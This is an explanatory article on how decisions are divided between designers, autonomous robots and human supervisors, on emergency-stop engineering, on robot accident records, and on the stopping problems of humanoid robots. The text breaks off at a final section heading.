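# Designers, Machines and Human Supervisors: Who Decides and Who Can Stop an Autonomous Robot

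## Decisions made by designers, by machines and by supervisors

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements for a time without a person steering it. Warehouse vehicles, driverless taxis and missile batteries set to fire automatically are examples, but none of them makes every decision itself. Engineers make many decisions before anyone switches the machine on, and the machine makes more as it runs. Others are left to a human supervisor, who may watch the machine, respond to its requests, overrule it or press an emergency stop button. Safety depends on how these decisions are divided, because some person or circuit must be able to recognise a danger in time to act.

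A machine's *design-time specification* is the set of rules, limits and fallback behaviour that designers fix before it runs. *Runtime autonomy* means that the machine chooses its own actions while it operates. *Decision automation* means handing a decision to a machine so that no person has to make or approve it while the machine runs.

### One warehouse vehicle

An ordinary example is the LD series, a wheeled platform from the Japanese automation company Omron that carries parts around factories and warehouses. Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* (2019) shows how much the designers decided in advance. They limited the vehicle to 2.1 metres per second forwards and 0.3 in reverse, and a safety circuit stops it if its wheel sensors measure a higher speed. A laser scanner monitors a protective field around the vehicle, and an obstacle in the active field triggers a stop whenever the vehicle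 is moving faster than 0.3 metres per second. The customer's staff add further rules by marking forbidden areas on the vehicle's map. In front of a loading dock, they must also put up a physical barrier at least 190 millimetres high, because the laser cannot detect anything lower.

Within those limits the vehicle picks its own route. *Chapter 2* of the safety guide for a related vehicle, the Mobile Robot HD, describes how that vehicle responds, without human involvement, when something enters the laser field. It halts, waits at least two seconds, checks that it has room and plans a way round. If it can't find one, it gives up the job and waits for the fleet-management software to assign another.

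People keep control of the emergency stop, which halts the machine independently of its normal control program. Anyone near the LD vehicle can press it. The vehicle then slows to a halt, cuts power to its motors and applies its brakes. This is its safe state, the condition in which it poses no unacceptable danger. It stays in this state until someone releases the button and enables the motors again.

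A safety sensor, rather than a person, triggers a *protective stop*. According to the *Safety functions overview* from the Danish manufacturer MiR, its warehouse robot restarts by itself after stopping for a person in its path, once the sensor's field has been clear for two seconds. After an emergency button stop, a person must press Restart. The same is true after the robot exceeds its speed limit, even though that stop is automatic. The designers decided in advance which stops the robot can end by itself, presumably reasoning that a person in the way is routine and an overspeeding robot is faulty.

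### In the loop, on the loop, out of it

Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, gives the standard definitions of two terms for a person's role in a machine's decisions. With a *human in the loop*, the machine works for a while, then waits for a person's approval before continuing. With a *human on the loop*, the machine does the task by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Nahavandi's example of the second is the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun. Once a crew has activated it, it finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself, but it has an abort button. When nobody approves the action and nobody can intervene, the human is *out of the loop*.

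An *override* is an intervention that replaces or cancels what a machine or a person is doing. In an *escalation*, the machine requests a decision or information from a person.

The loop labels fit individual decisions better than whole machines, because one machine can need different labels for different decisions. The warehouse vehicle drives round a pallet with nobody in the loop, but after an emergency stop it cannot move until a person allows it to. Nahavandi classifies the Patriot air-defence system as "in the loop" because it holds fire until an operator confirms, but crews can also switch it to a mode in which it fires unless they object.

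### Levels of automation and what they hide

Engineers have often wanted a single number to describe how people and machines share decisions. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Cummings (2014) summarises its ten levels in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. From level 7 it acts without asking. It reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

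At level 5 the machine stops if the person does nothing, whereas at level 6 it proceeds.

The scale gives a machine a single level, but a machine does many things at once. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the earlier scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asking which functions to automate as well as how far. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) recount in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* that the newer model distinguishes gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level. The warehouse vehicle would score near 10 on choosing a path and close to 1 on deciding to restart after an emergency stop, so an average would describe neither function.

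A task force of the US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, recommended that the military drop the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues endorse that recommendation and quote the panel's reasoning that a mission's functions change as it proceeds, and that the work may be divided differently between human and computer for each. They would rather ask how well a machine can manage without help and how much freedom people allow it. These can differ, as they did for NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than their controllers let them do, because a mistake would have been so serious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the same distinction for software agents, treating the level of autonomy as something developers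 choose for a given set of capabilities.

Cummings is less critical of the old scale and points out that nobody meant it as a rigid design rule. It gave engineers a way to discuss the person's role when many of them saw the person as a disturbance to design out. That seems fair, and "Level 6" is still the quickest way to say "it will act unless you stop it". But a single number for a whole robot leaves out what an accident investigator would want to know.

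Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers and found 235 that defined autonomy or implied a definition. About three quarters of these (178) meant the absence of a human operator while the robot runs, which leaves out the designers. Kim and colleagues call this absence *operational autonomy* and list five other forms. *Intentional autonomy* is the degree to which the robot pursues a goal it represents internally, and *shared autonomy* is the degree to which person and robot both take a purposeful part at runtime. *Cognitive autonomy* concerns how far the robot reasons, and *physical autonomy* concerns how far it moves or powers itself. *Non-deterministic autonomy* is the degree to which people left the robot's behaviour unspecified before runtime.

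Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a destination. One version follows a script that tells it to move forward one metre, turn left and move forward another metre. Another is told only to navigate to the goal. Neither has an operator, so on the usual scale they are equally autonomous. But if someone leaves a crate in the corridor, the scripted robot can cope only if its designers thought of crates, whereas the second can look for another route. Kim and colleagues admit that they do not know how to measure this form of autonomy, since a program also determines what the second robot does. The distinction is still useful after a failure, because investigators can look for a particular instruction in the first case and examine how the planner handles situations nobody listed in the second.

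### The time budget

Whether a person can prevent a particular harm is partly a matter of arithmetic. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of danger and the harm. For an intervention to be sure of working,

**noticing + deciding + communication delay + stopping < time until harm**

Suppose a warehouse vehicle is travelling at 2 metres per second when a person steps out from behind a rack 4 metres ahead and stands still. Without braking, the vehicle would reach the person in 2 seconds. It brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it takes 1 second to stop. The scanner and its circuits take 0.2 seconds to react. A supervisor watching a video feed in another room takes 0.8 seconds to notice the person and 0.7 seconds to decide and press a button, and the link adds 0.3 seconds. These numbers are all assumptions, though not unreasonable ones. *Maximum protective field range*, a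 page from a safety scanner's manual, gives a basic response time of 80 milliseconds before additions for repeated sampling and data transmission, and Cummings puts the lag between human nerve and muscle alone at about half a second.

| Who stops the vehicle | Speed | Noticing | Deciding | Delay | Stopping | Total | Time until harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 2 m/s | 0.2 s (with deciding) | – | – | 1.0 s | 1.2 s | 2.0 s | Stops 2.6 m short |
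| Remote supervisor | 2 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s | 2.8 s | 2.0 s | Hits the person at about 1.5 m/s |
| Remote supervisor | 1 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 2.3 s | 4.0 s | Stops about 2 m short |
| Remote supervisor, looking elsewhere for 3 s | 1 m/s | 3.8 s | 0.7 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 5.3 s | 4.0 s | Hits the person at full speed |

The inequality is slightly too strict for a vehicle, which covers less ground while braking than it would at full speed, so a total just over the limit can still end in a near miss. The supervisor in the second row is still too late, because the vehicle has covered 3.6 of the 4 metres before the brakes engage and needs another metre to stop.

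The supervisor is no quicker in the third row than in the second, but the speed limit is half as high. The decision to lower it was made at design time, and it gave the supervisor a job that a human could do.

Designers make the same calculation for the machine's own reactions. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* describes preset protective fields that grow as the robot drives faster, so that it has room to stop. That room is sufficient only if the load and the floor's grip stay within MiR's specifications. The scanner's reaction time can also vary. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* explains that, by default, a scanner must pick up an object on two successive sweeps before it counts as detected, and that switching between fields adds further time. The standard ISO 13855 gives the general method for calculating such separation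 distances, and DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, points out that the 2025 revision includes extra distances that depend on the application.

ISO (2020) defines a driverless truck as one that travels automatically and whose safe operation does not depend on an operator, which in effect means that safety cannot rely on a person reacting in time. ISO (2023) lists autonomous mobile robots among the examples of such trucks.

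### The case for a supervisor, and the doubts

The main reason to keep people involved is that designers cannot think of everything. Cummings observes that planning algorithms take account only of the variables that somebody identified and could quantify at the design stage. Bradshaw and colleagues make a similar point about software that works well in the conditions its designers had in mind and fails badly outside them. Some gaps are known. MiR's *General safety precautions* warns that the robot cannot reliably detect the forks of a forklift or an empty pallet, because its safety-rated scanners detect objects in only a single plane, and asks sites to tell their staff. The same staff must also deal, without warning from the manual, with gaps nobody has found yet.

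People can be very good at making decisions that no procedure could make for them, when they have time. Cummings gives the example of an airliner that lost thrust over New York in 2009. The captain had minutes, and judged that the Hudson River was a better place to land than a nearby airport. Meanwhile, the flight computers made the constant small corrections needed to trim the aircraft and worked out the best gliding speed.

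Accountability is another reason people give. Bradshaw and colleagues note that only people are held responsible for consequences, and only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. This is true, but naming a responsible supervisor does not help prevent a collision during the two seconds in the table, and it can leave someone blamed for a collision they had no means of preventing. Responsibility is more useful earlier, when the person who will have to answer for an injury is choosing the speed limit.

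A supervisor can also act as an independent check, because a person sees things differently from the machine and tends to make different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research, and treats the human override as part of a system's basic structure, separate from whatever division of control applies at a given moment. But the check is less independent when the supervisor relies on the machine's own sensors. A worker standing beside a forklift can see its forks, while a remote supervisor looking through its cameras may miss whatever the cameras miss. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the pilots received false readings and, according to Cummings, lacked the experience to cope with the uncertainty.

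Even good information doesn't help a supervisor who has stopped paying attention. Cummings cites vigilance research that puts the limit of sustained attention at 20 to 30 minutes, and a reliable robot gives its supervisor little to watch. Reinmund and colleagues quote the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley on what she calls the automation conundrum: the better the automation, the less likely its supervisors are to know what is going on when they have to take over. Machines that give no sign of what they are about to do, which the engineer David Woods calls "strong silent automation", make this problem worse.

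Assigning several robots to each person makes all of these problems worse, as the last row of the table shows. If a supervisor looks at another vehicle's screen for three seconds, the delay uses up more than the margin gained by lowering the speed. The connection can also fail. Reinmund and colleagues describe rescue robots that an operator drives remotely while the connection is good and that must manage by themselves when it drops, so a robot may lose its supervisor in the middle of a task.

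Whether a given robot should have a supervisor depends on the decision and on how many seconds there are to make it. Four questions cover most of what matters in a particular case: who or what noticed the danger, if anything did (a sensor, a supervisor or a bystander); who could act on it; how much time there was between the first sign and the harm; and what effect stopping had. Someone may have noticed the danger but had no stop button, while the person who had one was looking at something else. A warehouse vehicle is nearly always safer at rest with its brakes on than in motion, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person it stopped to protect.

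## Emergency stops on factory robots

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is among the easiest robots to stop safely, because it can't roll away or fall over and its brakes hold it still when its motors lose power. Engineers have standards for wiring its emergency stop and published failure rates for the parts. But accident records suggest that an emergency stop would have come too late for many of the people factory robots have killed or injured.

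### From the button to the brakes

Suppose a robot arm is lifting castings inside a fenced cell, and a worker outside sees something wrong and hits the red button by the gate. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens divide the machine's response into detection, evaluation and reaction. They illustrate the three stages with the company's reference design for an ordinary machine.

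Pressing the emergency stop button forces open two electrical contacts, each in its own circuit. Current flows through both circuits while the machine runs, so a cut cable has the same effect as a press. An input module compares the two circuits and treats a mismatch as a fault. When the circuits open, a safety controller, whose stop program runs separately from the program that moves the arm, switches off the output that holds two contactors closed. Contactors are heavy-duty electrical switches, and these two sit one after the other in the supply to the motors, so either can cut the power if the other has welded shut. On a typical arm, current also holds the brakes off, and springs clamp them on when the current stops.

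The stop latches, as it does on the warehouse vehicle. After someone releases the button, the arm stays still until somebody acknowledges the stop at a panel and gives a new command. Ding and colleagues trace this to the "no automatic restart" principle in ISO 13850, on emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines.

IEC 60204-1 also sorts stops into three categories. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately, as in the cell above. In category 1, the motors bring the arm to a controlled halt before the power is cut. Category 2 is also a controlled halt, but the power stays on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because an arm with live motors can start moving again if its controller has a fault.

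A Category 0 stop has the fewest parts that can fail, but the motors cannot help brake the arm. A fast, heavily loaded arm may swing off its programmed path before the brakes hold it, and some grippers drop what they are carrying. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) writes in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. A Category 1 stop is gentler, but it needs a safety timer that cuts the power whether or not the arm has come to rest.

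An emergency stop cannot depend on the program that moves the arm, since that program may have gone wrong. ISO 13850, which the legal scholar Perez (2026) quotes in *The Law of Stop*, requires the emergency stop to "override all other functions". Ding and colleagues' test robot can stop for obstacles using a laser sensor and its onboard computer, but they left that feature out of their safety case because nobody had established that it was independent.

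The safety controller runs its own software, which is a different kind of weakness. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### How often the circuit fails

Engineers grade a safety function by its *probability of dangerous failure per hour*, the chance in each hour of operation that a fault will keep it from working when needed. Faults that stop the machine unnecessarily don't count. The standard ISO 13849-1 converts this probability into a *performance level* from a to e. Level e, the highest, means fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

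The calculation takes in how long each part lasts before it fails dangerously, which parts have a duplicate, and what share of dangerous faults the self-checks catch. It also allows for a single event, such as a power surge, that disables both duplicates at once. In the Siemens design the self-checks on the button and the contactors catch at least 99% of dangerous faults. Ding and colleagues give the results under ISO 13849-1 and under a parallel standard, IEC 62061:

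| Stage | Hardware | Dangerous failures per billion hours (ISO 13849-1) | The same (IEC 62061) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Evaluation | Input module, safety controller, output module | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Total | | 7.35 | 12.4 |

A rate of 7.35 per billion hours means one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous running. A company with 10,000 such cells could expect one every year and a half. The second method rates the contactors five times worse and the button nearly eight times better for the same hardware, so the exact figures mean little. Both totals are well within level e.

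In the reaction stage, the figure counts only the two contactors, so a worn brake that lets the arm sag does not change it. Contactors also wear with every operation, so their failure rate holds only for an assumed number of stops a year. Ding and colleagues caution that a real cell needs its own calculation, using the failure data of its parts.

The calculation's biggest omission is the chance that nobody presses the button. Even on the pessimistic assumption that a dangerous fault could go unnoticed for a whole year, the chance that a given press would fail is only about 1 in 15,000. If the people nearby fail to press the button in one emergency out of ten (a guess, but not a wild one), the robot is about 1,500 times more likely to keep moving because nobody pressed it than because the circuit failed. Making the circuit ten times more reliable would hardly change anyone's risk.

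### Why the button comes second

According to Ding and colleagues, ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a complement to other protection, never as the main way of reducing risk. The main protection in their own robot cell is the layout, which leaves one side open, and a light curtain across that side. A light curtain is a row of light beams that triggers a protective stop when something breaks one of them.

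The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has the same priorities. Together with a companion document, it defines four ways for people to work close to a robot, none of which relies on a bystander pressing a stop button. The robot can hold a monitored standstill while someone is near, or a person can guide the arm by hand. The robot can also slow down and stop as people approach, or limits on its power and force can keep a collision from doing serious harm.

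Suppose a worker walks through the open side of a cell, one metre from the nearest point the arm can reach. At 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed designers assume under ISO 13855, the worker is within reach after 0.63 seconds. The light curtain that Ding and colleagues used responds in 11 milliseconds, the input module in their cell adds up to 10 milliseconds, and the safety controller adds up to 40. Assuming the arm then needs 0.4 seconds to stop, it is at rest within 0.46 seconds, while the worker is still at least 26 centimetres outside its reach.

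ISO 13855 turns this into a rule for where to put the curtain:

**S = K × T + C**

Here S is the minimum distance from the curtain to the hazard, K the approach speed, T the total time to stop, and C an allowance for how far a hand can pass between the beams before a beam detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 millimetres. The minimum distance is then 1,600 × 0.461 + 128, about 866 millimetres, so a curtain one metre away is acceptable.

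If a colleague at the button replaced the curtain, the arm would stop after 1.95 seconds, assuming the same 1.5-second reaction time used earlier for a supervisor. By then, the worker would have been within its reach for more than a second. To protect the worker as well as the curtain does, the colleague would need over three metres of clear floor and would have to keep a hand on the button all day. An arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres during the colleague's reaction time, compared with 12 centimetres during the electronic delay.

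A person can notice things that a light curtain is not designed to detect, such as smoke, a loosening bolt, or a colleague already inside the fence, and press the emergency stop. The button also matters once a machine has trapped someone, though cutting the power may not free them. The brakes that stop the arm from moving also keep it pressed against the person underneath, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes.

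### How factory robots kill and injure

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, was the first person in the United States to die in a robot-related accident. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that on 25 January 1979 the automated inventory system was giving trouble, so Williams had to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle, still running, crushed him from behind and killed him instantly. Nobody found him for half an hour. The robot kept working, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Nobody else had seen the danger and could have pressed a stop button in time, so Williams needed a device that cut the power before he climbed in.

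Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died in a robot accident at his plant in 1981. A safety fence cut the robot's power when unhooked, but Urada jumped over it and then accidentally set the arm moving. His colleagues saw what was happening and had a way to stop the robot within reach. Posch reports that they were unfamiliar with the controls and did not know that opening the fence would switch the robot off.

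Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless". The search turned up 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. Thirty-four involved stationary robots, and in 32 cases the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power. Twenty-four people died during maintenance, at least 12 of them while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

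The number of deaths hardly changed over the period, from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the next 13. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from 50,000 to 400,000 over about the same time, so the risk per robot has probably fallen. Maintenance accounted for 8 of the earlier deaths and 16 of the later ones, but the later records were more detailed.

Layne's count of deaths seems to be the latest, and NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* still refers readers to it. Injury figures are somewhat newer. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the US workplace safety regulator's severe injury reports. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and mostly resulted in broken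 legs and feet.

The largest set of cases, 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, comes from *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021). In 52% of them the machine caught or crushed part of the worker's body, and 36% were collisions. Of all the accidents, 43% happened during maintenance and 46% while the robot was in operation, mostly during irregular jobs such as picking out debris without stopping the machine properly.

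None of these studies counts the cases in which an emergency stop could have helped, and the raw data may not allow such a count. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* notes that there are no standard codes for robot injuries and that injury databases lack detail on how each injury happened. Still, someone clearing a jam is usually already within reach of the arm when it moves, so a colleague, if one is present, has perhaps a second to react.

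Pressing the button before entering the cell would have kept many of these robots still, because the stop stays engaged until someone resets it. But the proper method is *lockout*, because a colleague can reset a button without knowing that anyone is inside. In lockout, the worker switches off the power supply, padlocks the switch and keeps the key.

Layne describes three deaths that investigators examined in detail. In the first, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, which started a robotic platform moving. In the second, a worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine automatically began its next cycle. In the third, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated. All three machines still had power. For traditional robots, Layne mainly recommends enforcing the guarding and shutting down and locking out the power for any non-routine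 work.

An emergency stop button is most likely to help when a machine has caught someone but has not yet caused the worst of the injury. Some of the 191 people whom robots in Korea caught or crushed may have been in that position. A finger amputation happens too quickly for the button to help. Pressing the button during the emergency could probably have prevented a small minority of the 41 deaths in Layne's study at most, though the records have too little detail to be sure.

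### Buttons that nobody presses

Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour, but that doesn't explain why an experienced worker would reach into a running machine with a stop button nearby. Herrmann (2026) offers a reason in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*: an emergency stop can mean a costly interruption and a slow, awkward restart, so people avoid it and let the process run, or find a workaround.

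Herrmann proposes a separate intervention control that would suspend the automatic process temporarily. The system would stay active in the background and resume on the user's command or after a preset time. One example is the brake assistant in lorries, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch it off where cars join and then forget to switch it on again. They would not have to remember if a button suspended it briefly and signalled when it was working again.

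The diagnosis is plausible, but Herrmann argues for it from examples and does not measure how often people hold back. The remedy also needs care in a factory. The lorry driver briefly suspends a safety function, but a worker who pauses a robot may be about to put an arm inside it, and a robot that resumed by itself killed the worker at the forklift. A quick pause makes sense for a misaligned part that someone can watch from outside the fence, and if it caused little disruption, people might use it early, before a small fault became a jam. Anyone going inside would still need the power off and control over the restart.

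Cost can't be the whole explanation for why people don't press stop buttons, because they also fail to press ones that cost them nothing. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about a dozen people walked past before one of them called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes later. Perez adds that two riders had pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, more than twenty minutes after the fall. McCluskey died ten days later.

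An escalator is much easier to stop than a robot. In the accident, the danger was in plain view, stopping the escalator required no training, and there was far more time than it takes to press a button. The passers-by may not have known that they were allowed to press it. Afterwards the transit authority, the MBTA, stressed in a statement carried by The Nightly's *Escalator accident* that anyone can press the red "STOP" button at the top and bottom of each escalator. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) also advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach.

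An abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet, and Perez describes how Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalators' emergency stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it. A factory has less reason for such caution, since its staff are easier to train than the public and a false alarm usually only interrupts production.

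The MBTA ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and in July 2026 the same escalator at Davis caught a second person's clothing. According to Perez, somebody stopped it within about two minutes this time. The victim escaped with a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the person who pressed the button had been riding just ahead of the one who fell, whereas the people who passed McCluskey were on the staircase alongside.

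## Humanoid robots, which can fall when stopped

A walking robot's legs give way when it loses power, whereas a factory arm's brakes hold it in place. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the floor, free fall would bring it down in just under 0.4 seconds, and joint friction slows a real collapse only somewhat. Someone standing beside it, with the 1.5-second reaction time assumed earlier, would not yet have moved.

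Brakes in the joints would not solve the problem, because they would turn the robot into a statue, and a statue in mid-stride topples over. During a step, the centre of mass is often well ahead of the foot on the ground, and the robot stays up by putting its other foot down in the right place. Engineers call that place the *capture point*. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg, its distance ahead of the centre of mass is

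**d = v × √(h / g)**

where v is the walking speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 metres per second and a height of 0.7 metres, d is about 13 centimetres. A robot that receives a stop command in the middle of a step therefore has to finish the step, and it needs working motors, sensors and software to do so. It needs them afterwards too, just to stand still.

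A fail-passive machine stays safe without computing anything once its energy is gone, whereas a humanoid stays safe only while its balancing software works. Ding and colleagues call this difference the *fail-passive gap*. Stopping more abruptly doesn't necessarily help, because the halt itself can push the robot over. The designers want the quickest stop that won't make the robot fall, which depends on whether it has one foot or both on the ground.

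### The Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues built a normal safety system around the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, to find out how much of the system would still work. The robot walks between two workstations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres, picking up a one-inch cube and putting it down. A conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, a light curtain guards the open side, and there is an emergency stop button.

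Both devices send their signals to a safety controller outside the robot, as they would in a cell with an arm. But this cell has no contactors to cut the motor power, so the controller sends a stop command by radio using PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers and checks every message. Software on the robot's computer receives the command and makes the walking program halt the robot and keep it standing. If valid messages stop arriving, a watchdog timer, set to at most 192 milliseconds, triggers the same halt. The stop latches, as it does on a factory arm.

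The time from a broken light beam to a standstill has six parts. Some come from data sheets, some are settings the engineers chose, and some are measurements:

| Step | Time | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Specified |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Radio link delivers the command | 30–39 ms (limit 192 ms) | Measured (limit configured) |
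| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured on video |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, and the robot's own stopping accounts for nearly 90% of that. This assumes the radio link is working well. If the command arrived just within the watchdog's limit, the total would be almost 1.3 seconds.

The delay increases the floor space needed. Under the ISO 13855 rule, with the same 128-millimetre allowance as for the factory arm, a 1.12-second response puts the curtain at least 1.92 metres from the hazard, compared with 0.87 metres for the arm. A humanoid can also walk towards an approaching person. Ding and colleagues calculate its worst-case advance as its speed multiplied by the response time, plus a braking distance. At an assumed 0.5 metres per second, the first term adds 56 centimetres. The formula is cautious,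 since the response time already includes the stop, but even without the braking distance, the clearance comes to about 2.5 metres for a cell 3 metres long. They limit the problem by restricting the robot's speed and the points it may walk to. They have not yet published measured stopping distances.

They did test what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the cable behind it and stopped the controller itself, three times each. In all 12 trials, the G1 came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because even if the chance of a fall were 22%, about one in twenty sets of 12 trials would have no falls.

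On the robot's side of the system, the job that two contactors do for a factory arm falls to receiving software on an ordinary computer with no safety rating, and to Unitree's proprietary balancing program. Nobody has established how often either fails or what share of their faults a self-check would catch. Without those figures, the failure rate of the complete system can't be calculated, however reliable the light curtain is, so Ding and colleagues claim no performance level for it.

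Even the type of stop is unsettled. They tentatively compare it to Category 1, but the G1 needs power for as long as it stands, which seems closer to Category 2. That classification would rule it out as an emergency stop. A robot that has stopped correctly can also fall ten minutes later if a sensor drops out, when someone may be kneeling beside it to free a jammed cube.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

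The Siemens chain sends its command regardless of what the robot is doing. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked on a question the chain does not take into account: "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" Their team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, also used a G1 that takes objects from a conveyor.

They start from a fixed *fallback controller*, a separate motion program that takes over when someone or something triggers a stop. It tries to bring the robot upright, with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. The fallback never changes during the task, so each moment of the task has a definite chance of ending well if the stop comes then:

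**V(x) = the probability that the fallback, starting from state x, reaches the standing posture in time without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit**

The state x includes the robot's posture, movement and position in the room. It counts as stoppable if V(x) is above a chosen threshold. Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. They took moments from the robot's normal work, started the fallback from each in a simulator, and used the successes and failures to train the network. Most moments are easy, so the training method repeatedly looked for the region where the network's mistakes were concentrated and sampled it more densely. In simulation, this was nearly as accurate as sampling the same runs evenly and needed about 40% fewer simulated stops.

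In use, the monitor would estimate V continuously and, without anyone having to press anything, trigger the fallback while it still had a good chance of working. For example, if a robot were leaning further and further over a conveyor, the monitor should intervene before the robot reached a posture it could not stop from.

The network recognised stoppable and unstoppable states better in some conditions than in others. The rows below come from several versions of the monitor, so small differences between rows mean little.

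| Test | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, densely sampled training | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, floor with unusually high grip | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Physical robot, five new runs | 94.1% | 70.0% |

Changing the stiffness or damping of the joints had little effect on the monitor's reliability, but a high-grip floor reduced it. Sun and colleagues explain that the robot's feet normally slip very slightly as it brakes. When they can't slip, the forward motion tips the robot over the edges of its feet, a kind of failure that was rare in training. Replacing a factory's floor could therefore make the monitor less reliable even if the robot hasn't changed.

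The physical robot carried out the task, and the monitor assessed its real postures. But the researchers determined which of those postures were stoppable by replaying them in the simulator and running the fallback there. The 94.1% therefore measures the monitor's agreement with simulated stops, not the share of real emergency stops that would have ended well.

In the typical simulated failure, the robot's legs stayed in place while its upper body hit something, because the fallback raises the arms without accounting for the conveyor's position. Most of the failures were not falls, so the study is better evidence about collisions during a stop than about balance.

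These collisions were common. In evenly sampled data from the physical robot's runs, about 35% of moments were unstoppable. At that rate, about 4% of the moments the monitor classed as stoppable would actually be unstoppable, and more than a third of its warnings would be false. The risk rose sharply whenever the robot picked something up or put it down, so a monitor that intervened at every warning would repeatedly interrupt the robot's work. Sun and colleagues leave the connection between the monitor and the robot's controls to future work. They also suggest using the failures to improve the fallback. That looks like the better first step, because a fallback that took account of the conveyor could eliminate many of the unstoppable moments.

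They are more optimistic about certification, arguing that recognising over 99% of unstoppable states meets safety integrity level 2, an industrial grade that allows a rarely used safety function to fail at most once in 100 demands. But that figure comes from simulation, at a threshold where the monitor also rejected 38% of the stoppable states. On the physical robot's postures, it missed about 6 in 100 unstoppable ones. The grade also covers faults in the computer that runs the monitor, which the accuracy figures don't measure. Three Siemens researchers worked on both studies, and in the later one Ding and colleagues take the stricter view that a learned monitor cannot by itself supply the evidence needed for certification.

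### A certain command and an uncertain response

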